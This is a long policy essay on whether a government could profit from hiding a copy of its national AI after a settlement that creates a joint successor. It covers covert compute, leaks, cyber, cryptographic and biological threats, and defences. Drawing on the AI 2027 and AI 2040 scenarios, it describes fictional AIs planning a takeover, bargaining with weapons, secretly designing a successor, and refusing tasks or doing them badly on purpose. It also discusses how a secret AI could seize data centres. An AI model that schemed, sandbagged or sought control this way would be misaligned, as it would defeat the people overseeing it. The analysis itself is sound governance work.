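Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of how states handle secret military capabilities in peacetime, concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and the adversary may be unable to counter it. A file is easy to duplicate, which favours revealing it. But the joint successor gets better at devising countermeasures every month, so the longer the owner waits, the less it can hope to gain from revealing the file. According to a War on the Rocks essay on secret weapons, a demonstration that lets the opponent develop countermeasures can destroy both the weapon's military usefulness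 and its power to deter.

The AI Futures Project scenario has a good example of a side that bargains before its strength fades. Agent-4 and Deep-2, the leading Chinese model, have built up conventional and biological weapons but put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. They know they will soon lose their edge to Elara-3, an American model with much more compute, so they reveal their strength and negotiate. They would probably lose a war, but Elara-3 is averse to risk and wants to avoid mass death, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 get rights to three-quarters of space. This is fiction, but the reasoning is sound. A weaker party can get a lot from a stronger one that has more to lose, but it has to act in time, because the same deal would probably not be on offer three years later.

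### Rules that bind only the successor

Unlike the joint successor, the copy doesn't have to follow a charter that both powers accept. *AI 2027* gives some idea of what such a charter might contain. In its hopeful ending, a committee of executives and officials controls the leading American AI. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with it, so none of them can get superintelligent help in plotting against the others. The rules also forbid AIs from assisting unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.

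A charter between rival governments would presumably be stricter, and might require both to approve any action against either one's territory or officials. In the inequality from the Cold War test, d + r < D, time spent getting approval adds to the response time r. The copy's owner needs nobody's permission, so it can act within hours while the successor waits for approval.

This advantage doesn't shrink as the successor gets smarter, because the charter stays the same. It might grow, since people often respond to a more powerful AI by restricting it further. For example, in the AI Futures Project scenario, the US government is unsure whether it can trust Elara-3, so it lets the model keep running only under extreme controls.

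The remedy is a charter that is strict about attack and permissive about defence. It could let the successor fix software, look for undeclared chips and protect people in both countries without a vote, and require one only before using force. A power planning to cheat might resist those terms, but its resistance would be evidence of its intentions. The owner also can't assume that a model outside the charter will do as it is told. Agent-4 in the same scenario is willing to refuse requests, or deliberately do them badly, when they conflict with its goals.

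### Knowing the successor from the inside

If the national models helped design the joint successor, as they do in *AI 2027*, a hidden copy might contain information about the successor's weaknesses. But ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so a copy of the weights alone would contain nothing about the design work unless engineers had trained the model on it. Otherwise, the owner would have to keep the project's records too.

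There is also a limit to how well a weaker system can understand a stronger one. The post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* describes the Löbian obstacle, named after a theorem in mathematical logic. If an AI insists on successors it can fully understand, each generation is weaker than the last. The joint successor is supposed to be stronger than the models that designed it, so they presumably didn't understand it completely.

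A commenter on the post argued that an AI has an advantage over a successor it is building, because it can test the successor inside a simulated world. The commenter thought only an extreme gap in intelligence would overcome that advantage, especially if the successor starts with no memories of anything outside. But the hidden copy loses the advantage when the successor leaves the test environment and takes over most of the world's data centres.

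Inside knowledge probably loses its value faster than the other reasons to keep a copy, because every change to the successor makes the old records less accurate. The other power's model worked on the same design, so that power's engineers can find many of the same weaknesses and fix them.

A planted flaw could last much longer. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the three AIs secretly design Consensus-1 to enforce their division of space, and the arrangement holds for decades. But anyone who knows about a planted flaw can use it, so a government that had planted one would hardly need the old model as well.

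### The months of the transfer

The hidden copy is most likely to keep its value during the transfer, before the successor has most of the chips. In the AI Futures Project scenario, most data centres shut down temporarily, which makes hidden chips more important. With only 10% of the world's AI compute running openly, a hidden 5% would equal half the declared compute in use, and the hidden chips would still have their fast cables.

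Consensus-1 starts running in the spring but doesn't reach most of the world's AI chips until the end of the year. During the first months, the economy is in disarray and some people discuss leaving the treaty. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to return to their takeover plan if the treaty collapses. They consider the acute risk over only when Consensus-1 has the majority of the chips.

A hidden copy gives its owner very little while both powers still openly have their national models. It becomes unique once they destroy those models, and its usefulness then depends on how much the successor already controls. In the 2017 recipe, the original AIs shut down last, after all the resources have moved to the successor. A government that cheated then would have the only surviving national model but almost nothing to run it on. If the powers instead destroyed their models first, as a sign of good faith,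 the cheater could have the only advanced AI in the world for most of a year.

Destroying the old models last gives each side longer to copy them. The powers could reduce that risk by switching the models off early and sealing them under joint guard until the successor is in place.

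## Whether a hidden copy could be built up into a rival

A hidden copy falls behind the joint successor because nobody improves it. Its owner could change that by giving it chips and having it help design a better model, which would then help design a better one still. The copy's abilities on the day of the settlement would then matter less than how fast its owner could improve on them. The copy would become worthless only if this improvement were too slow to catch the successor, which depends mostly on how many chips a government could hide.

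### What growth needs

Building a better model takes chips, algorithms, data and research labour. The chips train the new model and run the experiments that show which ideas work. Algorithms are the methods for training and running a model, and better ones need fewer chips to reach the same ability. The data used to be mostly human-written text, but developers now also use large collections of practice tasks, many of which a computer can mark.

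Until recently, humans did almost all the work of AI research. Perrigo (2026) describes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards AI that improves itself, while also warning about the dangers. The AI Futures Project thinks AI companies are close to automating AI research.

Once AI systems do all the research that improves AI systems, progress could become very fast, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. A copy hidden before that point could help a secret research team but couldn't replace it, while one hidden later would be a much better starting point for building a rival.

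### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed work on secret AI projects is in *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo), a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, which delays superintelligence by about ten years, to 2040.

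The deal, called Plan A, has no joint successor, so applying its numbers to one is an extrapolation. Under Plan A, companies keep their own models, but they train them in data centres that the other side can inspect, and they publish nearly all their research. Regulators steer them towards improving AI by adding chips, which inspectors can guard, instead of inventing new algorithms, because a published idea can't be taken back. Under either arrangement, though, a cheater has much the same problem of overtaking a far better equipped programme with whatever chips it managed to hide.

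One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. At 800 watts each, the hidden chips would draw 400 megawatts, which makes the dam a sensible choice. By the ratios in *AI 2027*, they could run several hundred thousand copies of Agent-3 at thirty times human speed, so the project wouldn't be short of researchers. But chips that are running researchers can't also run the experiments needed to tell good ideas from bad ones.

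Half a million is fairly modest by the team's own estimates. Its supplement on covert projects estimates how much of the world's AI compute China could get without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of cheating, if China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States enforces the deal competently. The median is roughly 0.5%, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that, in the scenario, each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. It also reports that 0.001% of world compute is then about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 280 million.

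The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a larger number in *Introducing Plan A*, where inspectors fail to trace 1.5% of existing chips. These estimates are compatible because an untraced chip isn't necessarily in a secret government project. In the scenario, as Hamamoto explains, about 1% of sales have no known destination, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners have scrapped the chips. Half of these later turn up in data centres that analysts find in satellite images. A covert project would have some of the rest, plus any chips its government had kept out of the records from the start.

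*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China despite American export controls, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A government could hide chips it already owned without smugglers, but it would need them to get more chips.

Alexander assumes the worst case, in which a rival has hidden the full 1.5% and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that the rival would still need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage.

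### Whether a decade is too long

In the branch of the scenario where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives in 2031, so a pause in 2030 stops research about a year short of it. Yet the covert project seems to need until 2043 to match top human experts and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. One reader asked why it should take over ten years to do one year of work, especially when it can read almost everyone else's algorithms. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress, and the covert project has very little of it.

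One of the team's rules of thumb offers a rough check. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, reports the team's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the rule also works in reverse, a project with R times less compute than the open researchers would take

5^(log₁₀ R) years

to do one year of their work. The table applies this to a world with 280 million H100-equivalents, half of them used for research, and assumes that the hidden project uses all its chips for research.

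| Hidden share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Compute disadvantage | Years to do one year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end of the range) | 280,000 | 500-fold | 77 |
| 0.18% (the project under the dam) | 500,000 | 280-fold | 51 |
| 0.5% (median) | 1.4 million | 100-fold | 25 |
| 1.4% (high end of the range) | 3.9 million | 36-fold | 12 |
| 1.5% (every untraced chip) | 4.2 million | 33-fold | 12 |

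The bottom row fits Alexander's "north of a decade" well. In the story, the project under the dam takes about 14 years, not 51, so the scenario must already assume the project gets a lot of help, presumably from published research. On this evidence, a decade isn't too long an estimate. But the rule describes what happens when researchers get more compute, and nobody has tested whether it holds for a team with a hundred times less.

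The decade also depends on when the deal begins. Plan A starts about a year before AI can fully automate coding. One member of the team thinks the outlook on covert projects is very good with this timing, but that such projects would be much more worrying if the deal began once AI could fully automate coding, or later. A joint successor might come much later than that. In *AI 2027*, the two powers replace AIs that are already superintelligent, so the owner of a hidden copy would start with the level of AI that Plan A's covert project is meant to reach, and wouldn't have to wait a decade for it.

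A breakthrough in algorithms could also change the timetable. Another reader pointed out that, by one common estimate, a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the same as one H100. By that measure, the project under the dam has the processing power of half a million brains, and it is short of compute only because present methods use so much. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, expects that a more efficient approach will eventually let tens of thousands of groups around the world train superintelligence from scratch. A commenter who disagreed estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, new ideas will mostly help whoever has the most chips and will do little for a hidden project.

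One of the scenario's authors estimates a roughly 20% risk that, within the first ten years, a covert project overtakes the deal or gets close enough to force the other countries to act. The risk can be that high even if a typical project would need more than ten years, since some would be bigger or luckier. A co-author puts the chance of the deal breaking down or seriously decaying over the same first ten years at about 50%.

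A partly developed hidden copy would matter more if the settlement collapsed early. Its owner would re-enter the race with several years of secret research and might be the only power with a working programme. Plan A reduces this danger by letting each side keep a stored reserve of chips in proportion to what it had before the deal. The joint-successor settlement has no such reserve unless the powers add one.

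### Replacing chips and borrowing ideas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of more advanced AI, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. The higher figure matches the project under the dam. Even 10,000 would be plenty to run a national model, though very little for developing its replacement.

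Hidden chips also wear out. One reader of *AI 2040* understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, in which case a 14-year project would have to replace its whole stock twice. Chips left switched off would last longer, but they would do no research. Making new chips in secret would be very hard. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario cited China's attempt to build its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. The effort began in about 2019. According to Reuters, engineers finished a prototype in 2025, and the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. Even with state money and former employees of the leading manufacturer, the programme would take nearly a decade.

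The hidden stock of chips might also shrink because of the people involved. New leaders may regret the project, staff may reveal it, and a manager with a warehouse of ageing chips may be tempted to sell them to a government that is buying them back.

Ideas are much easier to replace. MIRI found that about two-thirds of the innovations it studied needed few chips, so a small secret team could have made many of them itself. The team might still have made less than two-thirds of the progress, because the remaining third may include the most valuable innovations, and researchers usually test many ideas that fail before they find one that works.

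A secret team can also copy. The scenario's author who gave the 20% estimate worked out how much progress would leak to covert projects under different rules on openness. The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which thieves can take only by stealing the finished weights. If a is the share of algorithmic progress that leaks and w the share of weights that leak, then

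total leak = ½a + ½w

| Rule | Algorithmic progress that leaks | Weights that leak | Total leak | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training code and algorithms are public | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors see the research and pass on agreed safety information | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors see the research and report almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | None |

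Plan A deliberately uses the rule that leaks the most information, so that outsiders can check that nobody is building something dangerous or giving a model secret loyalties. It accepts that a hidden project will read the same papers.

The strictest rule would be hard to apply to a joint successor, at least at first, because engineers from both powers would design it. If the cheater's engineers learned every algorithm but never got the weights, the formula would give a leak of 50%. The leak would shrink if the successor later did its own research and kept the results from both governments, but the governments would then be less able to check what it was becoming. Another option, suggested by Forethought, is to design advanced software and hardware for each other, so that the software runs very inefficiently on the chips a covert project is likely to have.

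Data might be harder to copy than algorithms. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post expected high-quality data to replace compute as the main constraint by 2028 to 2030. Another doubted this, citing AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, without any human games. Both may be right about different subjects. A hidden model could practise mathematics and programming indefinitely, because a computer can check the answers. Improving at medicine or at running a factory would be much harder without patients or a factory to learn from. AI research mostly requires mathematics and programming, so a shortage of data would probably limit what a secret project could do with its AI more than the project's growth.

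### The argument over 100,000 chips

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, write that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. That conclusion depends on the open projects continuing to advance. A reader of the scenario proposed stopping them instead. Governments would destroy many of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside. The reader estimated that if the deal later failed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again.

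The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips gives its owner little strategic advantage under Plan A, but it might give a lot in a world that had dismantled its compute. In the reply's example, set in 2040, people have learned to live without much computing, and negotiations over how to restart AI safely are dragging on. Meanwhile, a secret project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years away from automating AI research and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. This argument is close to Wiesner's about missiles, with open AI development in place of the permitted arsenal.

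The reader answered that Plan A is the more vulnerable of the two. In a world without advanced chips or robots, a secret AI has very little to take over. Unless it can build unbeatable weapons in a basement, it would first have to build robots, factories and drones, and other countries would notice. Under Plan A, these already exist. A secret AI that was smarter than the public ones could work out how to move a few per cent of the world's enormous data centres out of reach of attack, then connect itself to them and to the robots and drones.

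The scenario's growth figures support both arguments. World compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, according to Hamamoto. By then the 500,000 chips under the dam make up 0.0008% of the total, down from about 0.18%, so the hidden project is almost irrelevant as a competitor. But 1% of the total is now 600 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as the whole world had at the start of 2029, and a cheater who captured that 1% for a few months could do a great deal.

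The reader's argument holds only if the secret AI is smarter than the AIs it has to get past. That is unlikely while the open AIs improve on a thousand times as many chips, but it becomes more likely if they stop improving. In Plan A, companies raise the abilities of their models from 2030 to 2035 and then pause at the level of top human experts until about 2040, while robots and data centres remain everywhere. A hidden project would have its best chance during that pause.

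Commenters also disagreed about whether any government would try. The reader thought that a country frightened enough to blow up its own chip factories would be too frightened to run a secret AI project. Someone else replied that each power could still gain from having a stronger AI than the deal allowed. If both were very afraid of AI, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still have a reason to exceed it. Another commenter said that countries sometimes keep their word even when doing so isn't in their narrow interest.

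Fear may deter a government from building up a hidden copy more than the game theory suggests, because a covert project is dangerous for its owner too. Hamamoto reports that Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimates only a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended) in an ordinary race to superintelligence. A small secret team with few safety researchers and nobody to check its work is unlikely to do better. A government that believed this might keep the copy as insurance and never try to improve it.

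### Stored-up compute

The growth that leaves a hidden project behind has a cost, and Forethought's critique is mostly about that cost. Plan A holds back new algorithms at the brink of an intelligence explosion while the world keeps building data centres. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using the rule that ten times the compute means five times the speed, an intelligence explosion would be

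5² = 25 times faster in 2033, and 5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040.

Forethought rounds the second figure to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Algorithms accumulate in the same way. Companies publish new ones, regulators forbid those that are dangerous, and a cheater could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute to try this also keeps rising, and each might then strike first for fear that another will.

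All of this concerns the declared data centres. A hidden cluster gets no speed-up from chips that belong to someone else, so the declared chips would not make the project under the dam any faster in 2040. The danger arises if a cheater can load its hidden copy onto the declared chips, which were built under the settlement. With 1% of those chips in 2033, it would have about as much compute as the whole world had when the deal began. By the team's rule, it could then finish an intelligence explosion in well under a year.

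So it matters a lot whether the successor's chips can run anything else. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, they can't, which would largely solve this problem. Plan A relies instead on the threat of attack, with each country building its data centres where the other can easily strike them. Forethought doubts that this threat would work if an intelligence explosion took only days.

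Forethought leans towards starting with a different approach, in which governments would stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. There would then be less hardware to capture and more time to react. The main drawback is that better chips probably give safer progress than better algorithms, because companies with plenty of compute can use models whose reasoning people can read. Another drawback is that software, unlike data centres, leaks to covert projects. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for trying software first because governments could add chips later if they had to, whereas nobody would want to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of chips already built.

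How the joint successor grows affects which kind of hidden project would be more dangerous. If it grows by adding chips, a small project falls behind quickly but has more chips to capture. If it grows through better software, the cheater's engineers can take some of each improvement back to the hidden project, but they will find little spare hardware to run it on.

### A successor that keeps moving and one that stands still

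Some simple algebra shows how much the successor's own speed matters. Measure progress in units of one year's work at racing pace. Let g be the successor's progress each year, h what the hidden project achieves on its own chips, and λ the share of the successor's progress that leaks. The project then advances by h + λg a year, and the gap between them grows by

(1 − λ)g − h

For the median project, h is about 1/25, or 0.04. This section uses Plan A's leak of 38% for λ. The table compares a successor that improves at racing pace, one that improves at one-sixth of that pace, and one that doesn't improve. The one-sixth figure comes from Lifland's estimates that the dangerous stretch of AI progress would take about a year in a race and about six years under Plan A.

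| Successor's pace | Successor's progress in ten years | Hidden project's progress in ten years | Gap after ten years | Time for the project to advance by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing pace | 10 | 4.2 | Project 5.8 behind | 2.4 years |
| One-sixth of that | 1.7 | 1.0 | Project 0.6 behind | 10 years |
| None | 0 | 0.4 | Project 0.4 ahead | 25 years |

With these numbers, the hidden project gains on the successor only if the successor slows to less than about a fifteenth of racing pace, so a settlement could be quite cautious and still stay ahead. But the last column shows that the hidden project reaches any fixed level of ability sooner when the successor moves faster, because the project relies on the leaks. A fast-moving successor therefore helps an owner who only needs a model good enough for one particular attack.

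Real progress would be less steady than this. The project's research would speed up as its AI improved, so a project that looked hopelessly slow for eight years might make most of its progress in the ninth. Leaving the successor unimproved is therefore riskier than it looks in the table, because the project might overtake it suddenly.

A hidden copy looks harmless as a competitor to a successor that keeps improving if the successor was clearly ahead on the day of the settlement, if a good part of its progress stays secret or needs hardware that the cheater lacks, and if the cheater can't run its own model on the successor's chips. Of these conditions, a late settlement is most likely to break the first. If the national models can already improve themselves when the powers sign, a copy could start its own intelligence explosion while the successor is still taking over the data centres. The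 number of hidden chips matters less than it seems to, because even the high end of the AI Futures Project's range is a small fraction of what the successor would have.

If the powers stop improving the successor, perhaps because they don't trust it to go further, the number of hidden chips matters a great deal. The hidden copy is then harmless only if the chips are few and the owner can't replace them, nobody finds a way to train powerful AI on a small cluster, and the pause ends before the project has time to catch up. A median project that starts one year's work behind would take about 25 years to catch up on its own chips, but a project with 1.4% of world compute would need only about 12. By that measure, a five-year pause is probably safe, but an indefinite one isn't. The worst arrangement would be to stop improving the successor's abilities while data centres and robots kept multiplying,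 because the hidden project would be catching up with the successor while the amount it could steal grew.

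## Whether a stronger successor can block what a weaker system can do

A hidden copy can be dangerous even if it remains weaker than the joint successor. A model that can break into a power company's network today can still do so in ten years if nobody has improved the network's defences.

Harms like this require a fixed level of ability, and an attacker gains little from having more. The copy's value for causing such harm falls only as defences improve, so it depends on whether the successor can build good enough defences and how long that takes.

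### Half a wall is little use

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of doing a given harm with the cost of preventing it. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 by one common measure. Scholars also use the term for how damaging or difficult an attack is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that asking which side the balance favours is very useful.

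Garfinkel and Dafoe showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that the balance can also change as both sides spend more. If the ratio were constant at 3 to 1, $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. But a defender who builds a wall along half its border gains little, because the attacker goes round it, while twice the money closes the whole border. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border open, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940.

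Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of hacking. A zero day is a software flaw that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system has N flaws, and the two sides search at random and find A and D of them, the attacker can expect to have

S = A · (1 − D/N)

zero days. With 1,000 flaws in the system, the attacker has 90 zero days if each side finds 100 flaws, 250 if each finds 500, 90 again if each finds 900, and none if each finds them all. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

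The article's formula extends easily to hidden models, although the article is not about them. The copy's effort stays roughly constant while the successor's grows, so the phase that favours the attacker never arrives. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, of which the copy can find 100. The successor finds 100 on the day of the settlement, and its total triples each year until it has found them all. The copy's zero days, meaning the flaws it can find that the successor has not, then fall from 90 to 70 after one year, 10 after two and none after three. After the first year, the successor is searching three times as hard as the copy, yet the copy's owner can still exploit 70 flaws. The successor's lead over the copy matters less than the share of all the flaws that it has found.

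In practice the copy might do better than this, because the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and programmers do so all the time. It might also do worse, because the model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If the successor can find every flaw the copy can, which seems likely, the owner has no zero days left once the successor has finished looking and people have installed the fixes.

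*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with outdated security, reports that more vulnerabilities are available than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If the copy's owner has the staff to exploit only five flaws, cutting the supply from 90 to 10 prevents no attacks. The threat would stay roughly constant for two years and then disappear in the third.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence ever reaches this point, presumably because an attacker can add warheads more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors.

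### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Scientists would try to keep the method secret and fail. Governments couldn't confiscate all the glass, and among millions of people who knew how, some would destroy a city. Bostrom considers it lucky that real nuclear bombs need materials that are very hard to make. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some discovery will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments get much better at policing and at cooperating. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation.

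The argument assumes that states can't watch people closely enough to stop small groups, that no global body can reliably solve shared problems, and that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. It also assumes that mass destruction becomes easy enough for a small group to carry out. In one of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years if it were a germ that could kill billions from a single release.

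Bostrom considers it an open question whether any such technology exists. The economist Robin Hanson replied in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on Overcoming Bias, that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive.

Far fewer people could use a copy in a government vault than could make bombs in Bostrom's example, where millions can. He points out that a few actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million would choose to do it. They become alarming when ordinary motives favour striking, such as fear that the other side will strike first. A government would have little to gain from releasing a germ that would kill its own people, though it might threaten to. It would be much more tempted to shut down a rival's power grid in a crisis. If someone stole the copy and published it, however, a very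 large number of people might be able to use it.

Bostrom also writes that a vulnerability can end if protection becomes affordable or the weapon becomes impossible to make. Otherwise the world stays vulnerable permanently, which he thinks may be true of nuclear weapons. Whether a much smarter joint successor could end the vulnerabilities that a hidden copy exploits probably depends on the kind of attack.

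### Proofs that software won't crash

A strong defender is most likely to succeed in software, where it can remove whole classes of flaws. The most thorough method is formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended and a computer checks every step. This used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many programs share. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

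The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs vast numbers of odd inputs to see whether they crash. This testing can miss an input that causes a crash, but a proof covers every input within its limits. If the proof is sound, a hidden copy could not find a crash within those limits, however long it searched.

But the guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply only to 239 entry points into the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Far more computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof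 covering a whole Linux program on x86.

A program can also be insecure without ever crashing, as when a banking website lets one customer read another's statements. Programmers call this a logic bug, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. To rule them out, someone has to write down exactly what the program should and shouldn't do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing this specification has become the bottleneck now that AI can do much of the proving. A proof establishes only that the code matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

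To block a hidden copy, the successor would have to verify or rewrite the software in operating systems, network equipment and industrial controllers, and people would then have to install it. The software work might take a year or two, judging by how much Claude did in one project. Installation would take longer, since hospitals and factories often keep equipment for ten years or more. The copy's threat to well-maintained systems could fall almost to nothing. The threat to old equipment would fall less, then stay at that level until someone replaced the equipment.

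### A flaw in the mathematics

A weakness in cryptography can remain useful long after it is discovered. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered that certain cryptographic methods used to secure internet traffic are weaker than experts had believed. No programmer introduced these weaknesses by mistake, because they come from the mathematics itself and were there from the start. The companies did not publish their methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

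If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a national model of similar ability could probably find them too. A hidden copy of that model could do so after the settlement, in a closed room. The successor could find them as well, but every computer that uses a weak encryption method would still have to switch to another method.

The switch is already under way because governments have long expected quantum computers to break the older methods. The replacements, called post-quantum standards, use different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new findings don't affect them. Both companies now plan to move their systems over by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Google's target is 2029. The American government has brought its deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. So even organisations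 with plenty of money and a strong reason to hurry expect the switch to take between several months and about four years.

Some of the weakness will outlast those deadlines. The US National Security Agency warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Nobody can re-encrypt a message that a rival has recorded, so a copy that can break the old methods could read it decades later. That would be an intelligence gain, but a shrinking one, because most secrets become less important with age.

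The replacement methods might also have flaws. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on. Later papers from the company reported weaknesses in the mathematics behind two of the American government's new standards. These findings did not break either standard in practice, but Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI say that this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they disclosed on 5 December.

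A stronger successor would help because it could attack each proposed method harder than any old model could. If it failed to break a method, the hidden copy would very probably fail too. The successor's lead protects people, but only once they are using the methods it has tested.

### Vaccines, masks and clean air

In biology, a defender's greater intelligence may count for less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable system for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one designed. A cure may be much harder to design than the agent. The paper also warns that a lead helps least when a field nears a performance ceiling, where little room for improvement remains. The outcome then depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

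A successor that could design a perfect medicine in an afternoon would still have to get it to people. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, and most people in the world waited longer. Faster design would have saved only a few days of those eleven months. Most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing, which a successor could speed up but probably not skip.

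Good masks and filtered air protect against almost any germ that spreads through the air, including one the successor hadn't anticipated. The difficulty is making and installing enough of them. The United States and China have about 1.75 billion people, so factories making five million reusable masks a day would need almost a year to supply one per person. Fitting filters in most large buildings would probably take several years, unless the successor had large numbers of robots. A network of laboratories testing sewage or air for unfamiliar genetic material would also help, so that people know when to put the masks on.

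These defences would take perhaps one to five years to build, and the old model's threat would stay near its original level for much of that time. It would then fall, but not to zero, because some people won't wear masks and a detection network can only identify an outbreak after the first infections. The remaining threat could still be worrying if a single release could kill a great many people.

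### Sabotage and persuasion

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the companies' more hopeful view that AI is already helping to fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years", which gives defenders a window to act. Many of the signatories sell AI or computing services, so they have an interest in both the warning and the claim that AI helps defenders.

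Sabotage through a network takes time, and a fast defender can interrupt it. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach depends strongly on how quickly defenders detect an intruder compared with how quickly the intruder gets past each defence. A simplified calculation, which is not the paper's own, gives an idea of the effect. Let a be the average time an intruder needs to get past one layer of defence, divided by the average time the defender needs to notice. If both times vary randomly in the simplest way, the chance of getting through n layers unnoticed is

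1 / (1 + a)ⁿ

With five layers, an attempt succeeds one time in 32 if a is 1, one in about 1,000 if a is 3, and one in 100,000 if a is 9. The chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts falls from near certainty to 62% and then to 1%. The threshold for network sabotage is therefore fixed only when nobody is watching, and it rises with the successor's speed when there is an active defender. Defenders can also slow the intruder, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

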